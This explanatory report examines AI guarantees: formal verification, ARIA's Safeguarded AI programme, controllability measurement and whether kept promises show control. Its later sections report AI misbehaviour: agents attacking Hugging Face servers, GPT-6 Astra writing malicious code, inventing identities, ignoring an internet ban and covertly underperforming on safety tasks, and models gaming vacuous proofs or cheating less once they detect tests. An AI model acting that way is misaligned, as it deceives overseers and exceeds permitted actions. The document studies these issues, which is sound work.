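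The guarantee doesn't cover whether the amount is correct, since both 71,522.50 and 715,225.00 fit the grammar. The constraint can even create errors, because a reader that would have written "illegible" has to invent an amount unless the grammar also allows that word.

A subtler problem is that the software rules out tokens one step at a time, which can distort the proportions of valid answers. Suppose that without the constraint, the reader starts its answer with 7 in 60% of runs and with 6 in the other 40%. Nine in ten of the answers starting with 7 are invalid, while all those starting with 6 are valid. Only 13% of its valid answers therefore start with 7 (0.06 out of 0.46). Under the constraint, 60% do, because the software allows the 7 and then forces a valid ending. Drawing complete answers and discarding the invalid ones would keep the proportion at 13%, but it takes more runs.

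### Why an unreliable model can give a guaranteed result

A checker that looks at finished answers can enforce much more than form. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts by mistake. If it accepts all the right ones, the error rate among accepted answers is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

When a model is right 1% of the time and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker never accepts a bad answer, none of the accepted answers are wrong, however bad the model is. The model's accuracy then affects only how many attempts it takes to get an accepted answer. With an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the model can never do the task, the system returns no answer, which is a form of abstention.

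For most tasks nobody has a checker with f = 0. A proof checker comes close. Languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean let a programmer state what a program must do, for every possible input, and then supply a proof. A small, well-tested piece of software, often called the kernel in Lean and similar systems, checks the proof step by step and doesn't care who wrote it. This also makes it useful in training. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) notes that a trusted kernel is much harder to fool because the proof must cover all cases. (ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.)

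An accounts office could have a model write a program that adds up the lines of an invoice and subtracts earlier payments, with a proof that the result is right for every list of lines. The invoice reader would then only have to copy the lines. The proof doesn't cover copying errors, so if the reader copies 9,750 as 9,150, the program will compute the wrong amount.

Success rates depend heavily on the language and the task. Dafny automates many proof steps that users usually have to write out in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the leading systems score above 90% on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and describes a "vericoding" benchmark of more than 12,000 programming problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the first results on that benchmark, and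 *AxDafny* (2026) gives newer ones for Dafny.

| Benchmark | What the model must supply | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, at release | Proof hints for existing programs | 68% |
| DafnyBench, June 2026 | Proof hints for existing programs | 92.7% |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Program and proof | 82.2% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Program and proof | 44.3% |
| Vericoding, Lean | Program and proof | 26.8% |
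| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium difficulty | Program and proof | 52% |

The vericoding figures count a problem as solved if any tested model solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% of the problems in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. GPT-5 is now old, and current models would probably do considerably better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean programming benchmark, cautions that strong results on formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code.

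The last row shows that proved programs can still fail ordinary tests. *AxDafny* translated the 52 proved programs into Python and ran them on the benchmark's ordinary tests. Only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. The proofs were valid, but the specifications had not required the programs to be fast.

A specification can also require almost nothing. If it requires only that the amount due not be negative, a program that always returns zero satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) deals with AI-written code that passes the checker without proving anything useful. The tricks include a missing requirement on the output, a requirement that is always true, and commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. A program can search for such commands, but deciding whether a specification requires enough takes judgement.

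### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

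For a system that pays invoices, the world model might cover orders, deliveries, bank accounts and how clerks make mistakes. The specification might require the chance of paying for undelivered goods to be at most one in a million per payment. The AI could propose any payment, and a separate component would release only those with a valid proof.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. "Pay only for delivered goods" is manageable, but "do no harm" has no agreed mathematical form. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of ARIA's programme in this field, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone must still list the harmful outcomes and define "doing nothing", which can itself cause harm, as when an office pays none of its suppliers. Ammann accepts that once AI does the proving, people's trust has to rest on the specifications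 and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and another part studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

This reply is reasonable for narrow tasks, where the specification can be far shorter than the system it governs, but it is weaker for a general assistant. In a call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) says that formal methods produce proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification. A harm that nobody thought to specify therefore remains possible.

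A second objection is that no model of the physical world is exact. Littlewood and Strigini had a similar reservation about proofs of ordinary software. In one benchmark from the verification contest, the verifier must prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone is represented by a small neural network trained to imitate its motion. In another, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using pictures from an image generator instead of a camera. A property correctly proved for either system could fail to hold on the real machine if the imitation is poor in some situation.

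Defenders have several answers. A world model can use ranges instead of exact values, so that the proof holds, for example, for any wind speed up to some limit. Wider ranges make the assumption more likely to hold but the proof harder, and beyond some width the claim may no longer be true. A monitor can also compare what happens with what the model predicts, and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. This helps only if the monitor detects the disagreement before the damage occurs and the backup is safe in the unexpected situation.

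Another answer is to start with computer systems, where the world model is most accurate. Ammann cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which proved software components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people. This is good evidence that proofs can improve security in practice, at least for software whose required behaviour engineers can write down. It provides little evidence about harms such as persuasion or bad medical advice, for which no comparable model exists.

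### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, had the largest published budget of any attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through such gatekeepers.

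ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need, but its *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists that part as cancelled. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in November 2025 that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought ordinary commercial progress would probably supply most of the capabilities the money was meant to fund, and that it was more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

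The revised thesis of May 2026 moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says a second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview adds that one of the programme's premises proved false. The planners had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it.

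The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Under its current call, teams work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions about attackers. A separate team then tries to break each verified system, which is sensible because an attack that succeeds despite a correct proof points to a gap in the specification or the assumptions.

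ARIA has thus moved from guaranteeing what an AI system does towards guaranteeing what it produces. It cancelled the machine-learning work before the main phase began, so the programme has not shown whether a gatekeeper for a powerful general model is feasible. The new plan depends less on the models behaving well, because a checker can reject an invalid proof from any source. But Ammann also wants AI to help people write the specifications, and says it is an open question how far they can rely on that help. If the AI left a requirement out of a specification, a proof checker would not detect the omission.

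## How can controllability be measured?

An accuracy guarantee doesn't show whether a developer can redirect the invoice reader, for example to return subtotals or to write "refer" when a total is illegible. Several research groups have borrowed definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, to measure this.

In control theory, a conversation with a model can be described as a system with a state, an input and an output. The state is the text so far, and the input is whatever the user or developer adds to it. The output is a measurement of the model's reply, such as its length, its formality or the amount it contains. The reachable set from a given starting state is every output value that some permitted input can produce. The system is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting state.

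For the invoice reader, the starting state could be an invoice and the input an instruction from the developer. If different instructions make the reader return the subtotal, the total or the word "refer" for one invoice, all three are in that invoice's reachable set. If the reader returns the total of a second invoice whatever the instruction, the second reachable set contains only the total. Across both invoices, the reader is controllable only on the total.

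### Searching for a prompt that works

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made an early attempt to measure reachable sets. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a short prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the model produce the target next. They call a model k-ε controllable if a prompt of at most k tokens can do this in all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

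They tested three very old models with prompts of up to ten tokens. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, they found a working prompt more than 97% of the time. When it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew the target from all the model's tokens, however unlikely, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

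These percentages are minimums, because a search can miss a prompt that works. Showing that no prompt works requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the passage alone pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can bring it back. The largest possible correction grows in proportion to k, so a longer prompt may still work. The proof doesn't cover a full model, which has many such layers with other components between them. The experiments also covered only one token of output, and the prompts did not have to make sense to a person.

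### Estimating a reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, estimates reachable sets with a statistical guarantee. It draws requests such as "Generate a story that is 76.19% formal" at random from a template, rather than searching for the best prompt, and measures what the model writes.

A formality score can take any value between 0 and 1, so they round it into N bins. A tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. A bin counts as reachable if a random request lands in it with probability at least p. The chance that m requests all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss any of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this at or below δ requires

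m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The brackets include N because m requests can't land in more than m bins. For ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the second term is 5.298/0.0513, or 103.3, so the company needs 104 requests. If none of them lands in a particular bin, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that random requests land there less than 5% of the time. With a single bin, the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound for test cases.

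Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small open model. They used 10,000 outputs to establish which bins the model could reach, then repeated the estimate 200 times. With 104 requests, the estimate included all of those bins in more than 95% of the repetitions, though about 40 requests would have been enough.

If p stays the same, adding bins raises the count only slightly, to 149 requests for 100 bins. But a model that spread its outputs evenly over 100 bins would put only 1% in each, so p has to fall to 1%, which raises the count to 757. Measuring formality and length together, with ten bins each, already takes 100 bins.

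### From one starting point to many

Cheng and colleagues estimate which values a model can reach from every start by drawing starting states at random, estimating the reachable set of each, and keeping only the values that appear in every set. Nobody can test every start, so they accept values that at least 90% of starts can reach. If fewer than 90% of starts can reach a value, the probability that 60 random starts can all reach it is below 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. With ten bins and 95% confidence in the final result, their formulas give about 60 starts and 200 requests from each, or roughly 12,000 conversations. Each start needs more than 104 requests because all 60 estimates must be correct together.

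The procedure is stricter than the definition. A value that 95% of starts can reach meets the 90% requirement. But if the other 5% can't reach it, a test of 60 starts keeps the value only about 5% of the time, because a single failure removes it. This example contradicts Cheng and colleagues' claim that their estimate never leaves out a value that qualifies. A low result may therefore come from failures at only a few starts.

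### Control that depends on the setting

In their main experiment, the researchers asked three small models for stories of a given formality. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening line, and the models had up to five turns. When a story missed the requested formality, the next message gave that target and the score another neural network had assigned to the story. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the formality values they requested.

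Without worked examples in the first request, none of the three models could reach the full range within five turns, and all of them tended to be too formal. With five examples, two of the three could. The table shows, for four tasks with five examples, the share of the range each model could reach from the starting points tested.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with a given formality | Less than 100% | 100% | 100% |
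| String of 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% | Less than 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with an average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Less than 100% | 100% | Less than 100% |

Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B could reach every level of formality but only 7% of the word lengths, and it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed the controllability test because its results depended on the opening line, which averaging over opening lines would have hidden.

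The word-length figures are estimates without a guarantee, because the guarantee covers only bins that contain at least 5% of a model's outputs. That task had 80 bins, so even a model that met every request exactly would put only about 1.25% of its outputs in each. Still, a figure as low as 7% is hard to attribute to chance.

Feedback helped in some conversations. When asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24% after a correction. In many other conversations, the models overshot the target after a correction. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones could reach more of the formality range. But without examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by an average of about 25 percentage points, compared with 33 for random guessing.

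Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, and warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a new request template, scorer or set of starting states. Frontier models are far larger than those tested and probably do better on such simple tasks, but the company would still have to run the test on its own invoices and instructions.

### Three meanings of control

People who say they can control a model may mean that some prompt produces the output they want, that a plain instruction produces it, or that the output changes in proportion to the request. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

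| Words requested | Words from model A | Words from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 700 | 1,600 |

Both models will copy out a text that the user pastes in, so for every length there is some prompt that works. But neither gives the right length when the user simply asks for it. Model B's output is always 20% shorter than requested, so a user who wants 1,000 words can ask for 1,250. The length of Model A's output barely changes with the request, so the user can't correct it this way.

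The coverage figures from Cheng and colleagues show whether requests from a template can together produce every value, not whether each request produces the value the user asked for. In an appendix, two image generators could reach the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. A user could get any saturation by making enough requests, but changing the number in the request had almost no effect on the result.

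### Following the plain instruction

Real models resemble both A and B. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on tasks with length limits from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). When a task asks for an exact length, a text that is too short by a fraction d scores 100 × e^(−5d), and one that is too long by d scores 100 × e^(−2d). A text that is 10% too short therefore scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82.

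When the instruction specified an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best, o3-mini, averaged 75.4 and missed the requested length by 13% on average. When the instruction set only a maximum, 19 models scored above 90. A maximum is much easier to obey because any short answer satisfies it, so a high score is weak evidence of control. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the inability of these models, all now old, to keep track of how many words they have written.

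Plain instructions can work well for controlling content and wording. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested control at three levels of detail. The broadest target might be an enthusiastic tone, the middle one celebratory emphasis, and the finest the word "hooray". They compared prompting with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. The table shows average scores out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B. The scores combine how well each answer expressed the target, how fluent it was, and how well it followed the rest of the instruction.

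| Method | Broadest level | Finest level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | About 3.0 | About 3.0 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 2.76 | 0.07 |

The other two models, which are also small and now old, showed similar trends. A developer who wants the invoice reader to write "refer" is therefore likely to get better results by asking for the word than by changing the model's activations.

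Users may also fail to find the right words for what they want. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the best output a model can produce from the output a person actually gets from it. Let r be the user's satisfaction. Then

best possible r − actual r = (best possible r − best r the model can produce) + (best r the model can produce − actual r)

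The last bracket is the steerability gap. To isolate it, Vafa and colleagues had a model rewrite a news headline, then asked people to get the same model to reproduce the rewrite. Participants saw the original headline and the target rewrite, had five attempts, and could not use words that appeared only in the target. The models had already shown they could produce the targets, but other people judged the results very satisfying only 17% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, no better than chance. The word ban made the task artificially hard, but users who can't picture the exact output they want face a similar difficulty.

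### Proportion and side effects

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a bigger request produces a bigger change by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to give innovation a larger share of a team's working time. When a request gave an exact number, the model used that number every time. When only the word for the size of the increase varied, ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" led to only five different typical allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" led to 50%, "moderately" led to 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%.

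The starting allocation affected the result even more than the word did. When the prompt stated that innovation currently had 75% of the time, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. A user who chooses between "slightly" and "somewhat" expects the choice to matter, although some convergence is reasonable because 89% leaves little room for a drastic increase and "slightly" has no single correct value. The study covers one model and one task.

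Requesting a level by number doesn't guarantee a proportional response either, at least for attributes such as style. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares written settings such as "formality: 2/7" with a control that strengthens or weakens the attribute while the model writes. Another model rated the results on the same seven-point scale. The ratings rose more steeply with the requested level under the control than under written settings in 29 of 35 comparisons. The ideal slope is 1, where each extra point requested adds one point to the rating, so a steeper slope is better only up to 1.

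A change in one attribute can also bring unwanted changes in others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested scores and the actual ones. It has two components:

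- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- The side effect is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5. A user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality unchanged, but the rewrite scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the model made half the requested change. The side effect is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

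Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, which had a median side effect of 0.718 and tended to make text more formal when asked to make it harder. Its median steering error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of smaller models.

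Better outputs were possible but rare. Keeping the closest of four rewrites from Llama-3.1-8B gave a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single attempt. Each doubling of the number of rewrites, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. A user would also need a program to measure every rewrite, which is possible for length but harder for tone.

Training helped more. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, training Llama-3.1-8B to reduce its steering error cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Side effects did not improve, but the comparison favors the untrained model because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

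### What an attacker can reach

A large reachable set also helps attackers. To find prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a search program that other researchers had developed for writing jailbreaks. Their measure doesn't distinguish a developer's instruction from an attacker's string, so a model that anyone can steer to any output gets a perfect score.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that common transformer designs can almost always produce any output if given the right input, however developers train them. They demonstrated this on GPT-2, a very old model, by finding an input that yields a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The proof assumes direct control over the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, so it doesn't directly apply to typed prompts. It also doesn't provide a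 practical way to find the right input, and an attacker who wants an exact text must already know that text.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes authorized steerability, which lets operators enforce the behaviour they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers elicit behaviour the operators forbid. Its experiments concern instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival. A short addition to the prompt could strongly increase or suppress signs of this tendency. When a model's weights are public, the mechanisms that give its builders reliable control are also available to attackers.

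The company could measure the developer's and a supplier's control over the invoice reader separately. To test the developer's control, it would run each invoice with different instructions and check that the reader can return the subtotal, the total or "refer". To test a supplier's control, it would keep the instruction fixed, vary the free text on the invoice and check that the reader still returns the right amount. Sampling can show that the developer's reachable set is large, but showing that the supplier's is small requires a certificate that holds for every input.

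Restricting what the system can produce may help with both. Vafa and colleagues note that a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable, though not very useful. When they limited an image generator to fewer random seeds, users could reproduce its pictures more closely, but the generator could make fewer of the pictures people might want. The invoice reader needs much less variety. If the software allows only the word "refer" and amounts printed on the page, the developer loses little, and a dishonest supplier can't make the reader return a figure that appears nowhere on the invoice. The supplier can still print a false amount and try to get the reader to return it.

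## Does keeping a guarantee show that a model is robust and under control?

Suppose the company promises in January that its invoice reader will get at most 1% of invoices wrong until June, whichever supplier sends them and however the staff word their requests. In June it checks the results and finds that the reader stayed within the limit. The argument that this is evidence of robustness and control has three steps:

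1. The company stated the result in advance, so it could predict what the reader would do.
2. The result held for many kinds of invoice and many wordings, so the reader is robust over that range.
3. The company chose the 1% level and the reader met it, so the company controls this part of the reader's behaviour.

No published work appears to make the whole argument. Carchidi comes closest to the argument's starting point, writing that a "general-purpose" model ought to carry out any task it is given at an expected level of performance, but draws no conclusion about control. Williams and colleagues give the first step some support by calling prediction before release a natural benchmark for how well developers understand their models. The second step follows from NIST's definition of robustness. The third step is a reconstruction loosely based on control theory, where a system is controllable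 if someone can bring its output to a chosen target.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers only the behaviour and the range of inputs named in the promise.

### Promises that could have failed

A kept promise is good evidence of prediction only if a worse system would probably have broken it. On the 299-invoice test for a 1% limit, a reader with a 0.5% error rate passes 22% of the time and one with a 2% error rate passes 0.24% of the time, so the better reader is about 94 times as likely to pass. A promise of at most 50% errors requires only five correct answers in a row at 95% confidence. The better reader manages this 97.5% of the time and the worse one 90%, so a pass is almost no evidence of which reader the company has.

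A promise can also be easy to keep because nothing has changed. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same. By their preregistered scoring rule, the forecasts were no better on average, though they did well on the rates that changed most. So a developer who promises that a new version will do about as well as the last one may keep the promise without understanding either version.

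Williams and colleagues updated their method after the model's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. That is a reasonable way to test a forecasting method, but a promise that customers rely on has to be made before the release.

### Where the performance comes from

A model that misreads 5% of invoices can meet a 1% error limit by declining enough of them, so the guarantee must include a minimum answer rate. Abstention is still a legitimate way to meet the limit. If the model declines only slightly more invoices than the abstention floor requires, its confidence scores must be good at picking out its mistakes.

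Filters raise a similar problem. Suppose one model gives harmful help in response to 20% of attacks, and a filter blocks 95% of those responses. Another model gives harmful help in response to 1% of attacks and has no filter. Both systems have a 1% failure rate, but the first system's rate rises to 20% if the filter breaks or somebody removes it. A customer who buys the complete system mainly needs the 1% figure. A tester judging how well the developer controls the model itself also needs the failure rate without the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the deployed product.

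The specification can also be too narrow to support conclusions about behavior it doesn't cover. Carchidi praises Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that solved every problem in a set of block-stacking tests, while the language model o1-preview did worse as the problems got larger. The planner's guarantee covers only planning problems, which is harmless because planning is all it can do, but a general model can do many things that no guarantee covers.

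In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, while trying to solve a test. OpenAI then built a test that recreated the temptation to cheat, and its model GPT-6 Astra cheated in 0.0% of cases, as the newsletter Transformer reports. OpenAI could therefore have promised a near-zero rate on that test and kept the promise. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated similar incidents in its own way, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to win the trust of the project's developers. It did this in some runs even though its instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

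Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, finds such sudden drops to zero discouraging because they suggest that the developer is fixing particular problems, not the underlying cause. The two results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that had improved in general and still failed in harder situations. Only tests that the developer could not have trained against can distinguish these explanations.

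### Did the developer choose the level?

An error limit only sets a maximum, so a model that never makes a mistake will meet it whether the company chooses 1%, 5% or 20%. The model's record is excellent evidence of accuracy but not of control, because control means that a different choice would have led to a different result.

A tester can check this by choosing the confidence setting or the target. For the setting, the developer states in advance what error rate and answer rate the reader will have at each of five settings, and the tester picks one. The target could be the subtotal, the total, or "refer" for every invoice above a certain amount. If the results follow the tester's choices, the third step of the argument is much better supported.

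A broken guarantee is just as hard to interpret. The invoice reader may have failed because the scans were illegible or because the model is too weak for the task, and neither is a failure of control. One remedy is to test control only on tasks the model has shown it can do, and to measure the gap between its best performance and the performance the developer can guarantee. Suppose the reader is right on 99% of a set of invoices with the best instructions anyone has found, but the developer can guarantee only 90% when staff write their own. The nine-point gap is performance the developer can't guarantee even though the model is capable of it. If the best result were 91%, the gap would be one point, and most of the errors would come from the model's limited ability.

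Part of any such gap comes from the sample size. Ten errors in 1,000 invoices is an error rate of 1%, but it supports a limit of only 1.69% at 95% confidence. Scoring more invoices would shrink that 0.69-point difference but not the rest of the gap.

OpenAI researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Ability doesn't explain the gap, and an instruction to be careful widened it by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model treats the safety tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. Whatever the cause, a developer who had promised equal effort on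 both kinds of task would have broken that promise, even though the model was able to keep it.

### Models that recognise a test

Guarantees based on sampling usually assume that the calibration cases and the later ones are exchangeable. This assumption fails if the model can tell them apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort conversations into tests and real use. Each model's result is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, which would be about 0.5 if tests and real conversations were exchangeable. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Some of this may reflect writing style, since about 11% of the variation in scores for real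 conversations came from which model had written the replies. The study asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they notice a test unprompted.

Williams and colleagues found an even sharper difference. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests. The ability appears to be growing, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

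The effect on a guarantee can be large. Suppose the invoice reader recognises the company's test invoices, perhaps because the supplier names are made up, and gets 0.5% of them wrong but 3% of real invoices wrong. If it also got 3% of the test invoices wrong, it would pass the 299-invoice test about once in 9,000 attempts. Instead, it passes 22% of the time. Adding more test invoices of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

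This matters only if the model behaves differently once it recognises a test, and here the evidence is mixed.

Some results show that models behave better when they have signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that made cheating easy. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment that removed the reasoning in which a model noted it was being tested, after which covert misbehaviour increased.

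Other results go the opposite way. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The purpose the model attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it supposed the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

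Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, which Anthropic produced on purpose by training a version of Claude on the worst tasks its researchers could find. Many of these tasks rewarded cheating. The resulting model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but agreed when a prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was visible.

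*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test.

Since the error can go in either direction, a company can't fix it by subtracting a standard margin from the test score, or assume that a bad result is a cautious estimate. Apollo Research accordingly told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way. It had earlier declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) discusses that case. Test scores still provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that, in the comparison of six models, those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

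The company can easily keep the invoice reader from recognising a test by letting it process real invoices, then picking some at random for a clerk to check. For a model that hasn't been released, the closest substitute is to replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. The GPT-5.2 detector labelled 5.1% of those replays as tests, about the same share as for real traffic. Replays are harder when a model uses tools, because software has to simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can reveal the simulation.

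### Keeping an ability below a limit

A developer may want to promise that a model will do badly at a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers. If the developer can keep that skill below a chosen level while other skills stay high, that looks like strong evidence of control.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The restricted model therefore failed twice as often, at 19% compared with 9.5%.

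Moonshot chose to work on the training data because it was publishing the model's weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that anyone who downloads the weights can remove a safety filter, but can't simply switch on knowledge the model never acquired.

The comparison with an otherwise similar version makes it fairly clear that the removal caused the drop. This shows that Moonshot could reduce the skill, but not that it could choose by how much. Its stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, which is relative to other models and doesn't set a target score. To test control, Moonshot would have had to name a range before training, such as 78% to 84%, and then produce a model that scored within it. Also, 81% is still a high score for a skill that the developer was trying to reduce.

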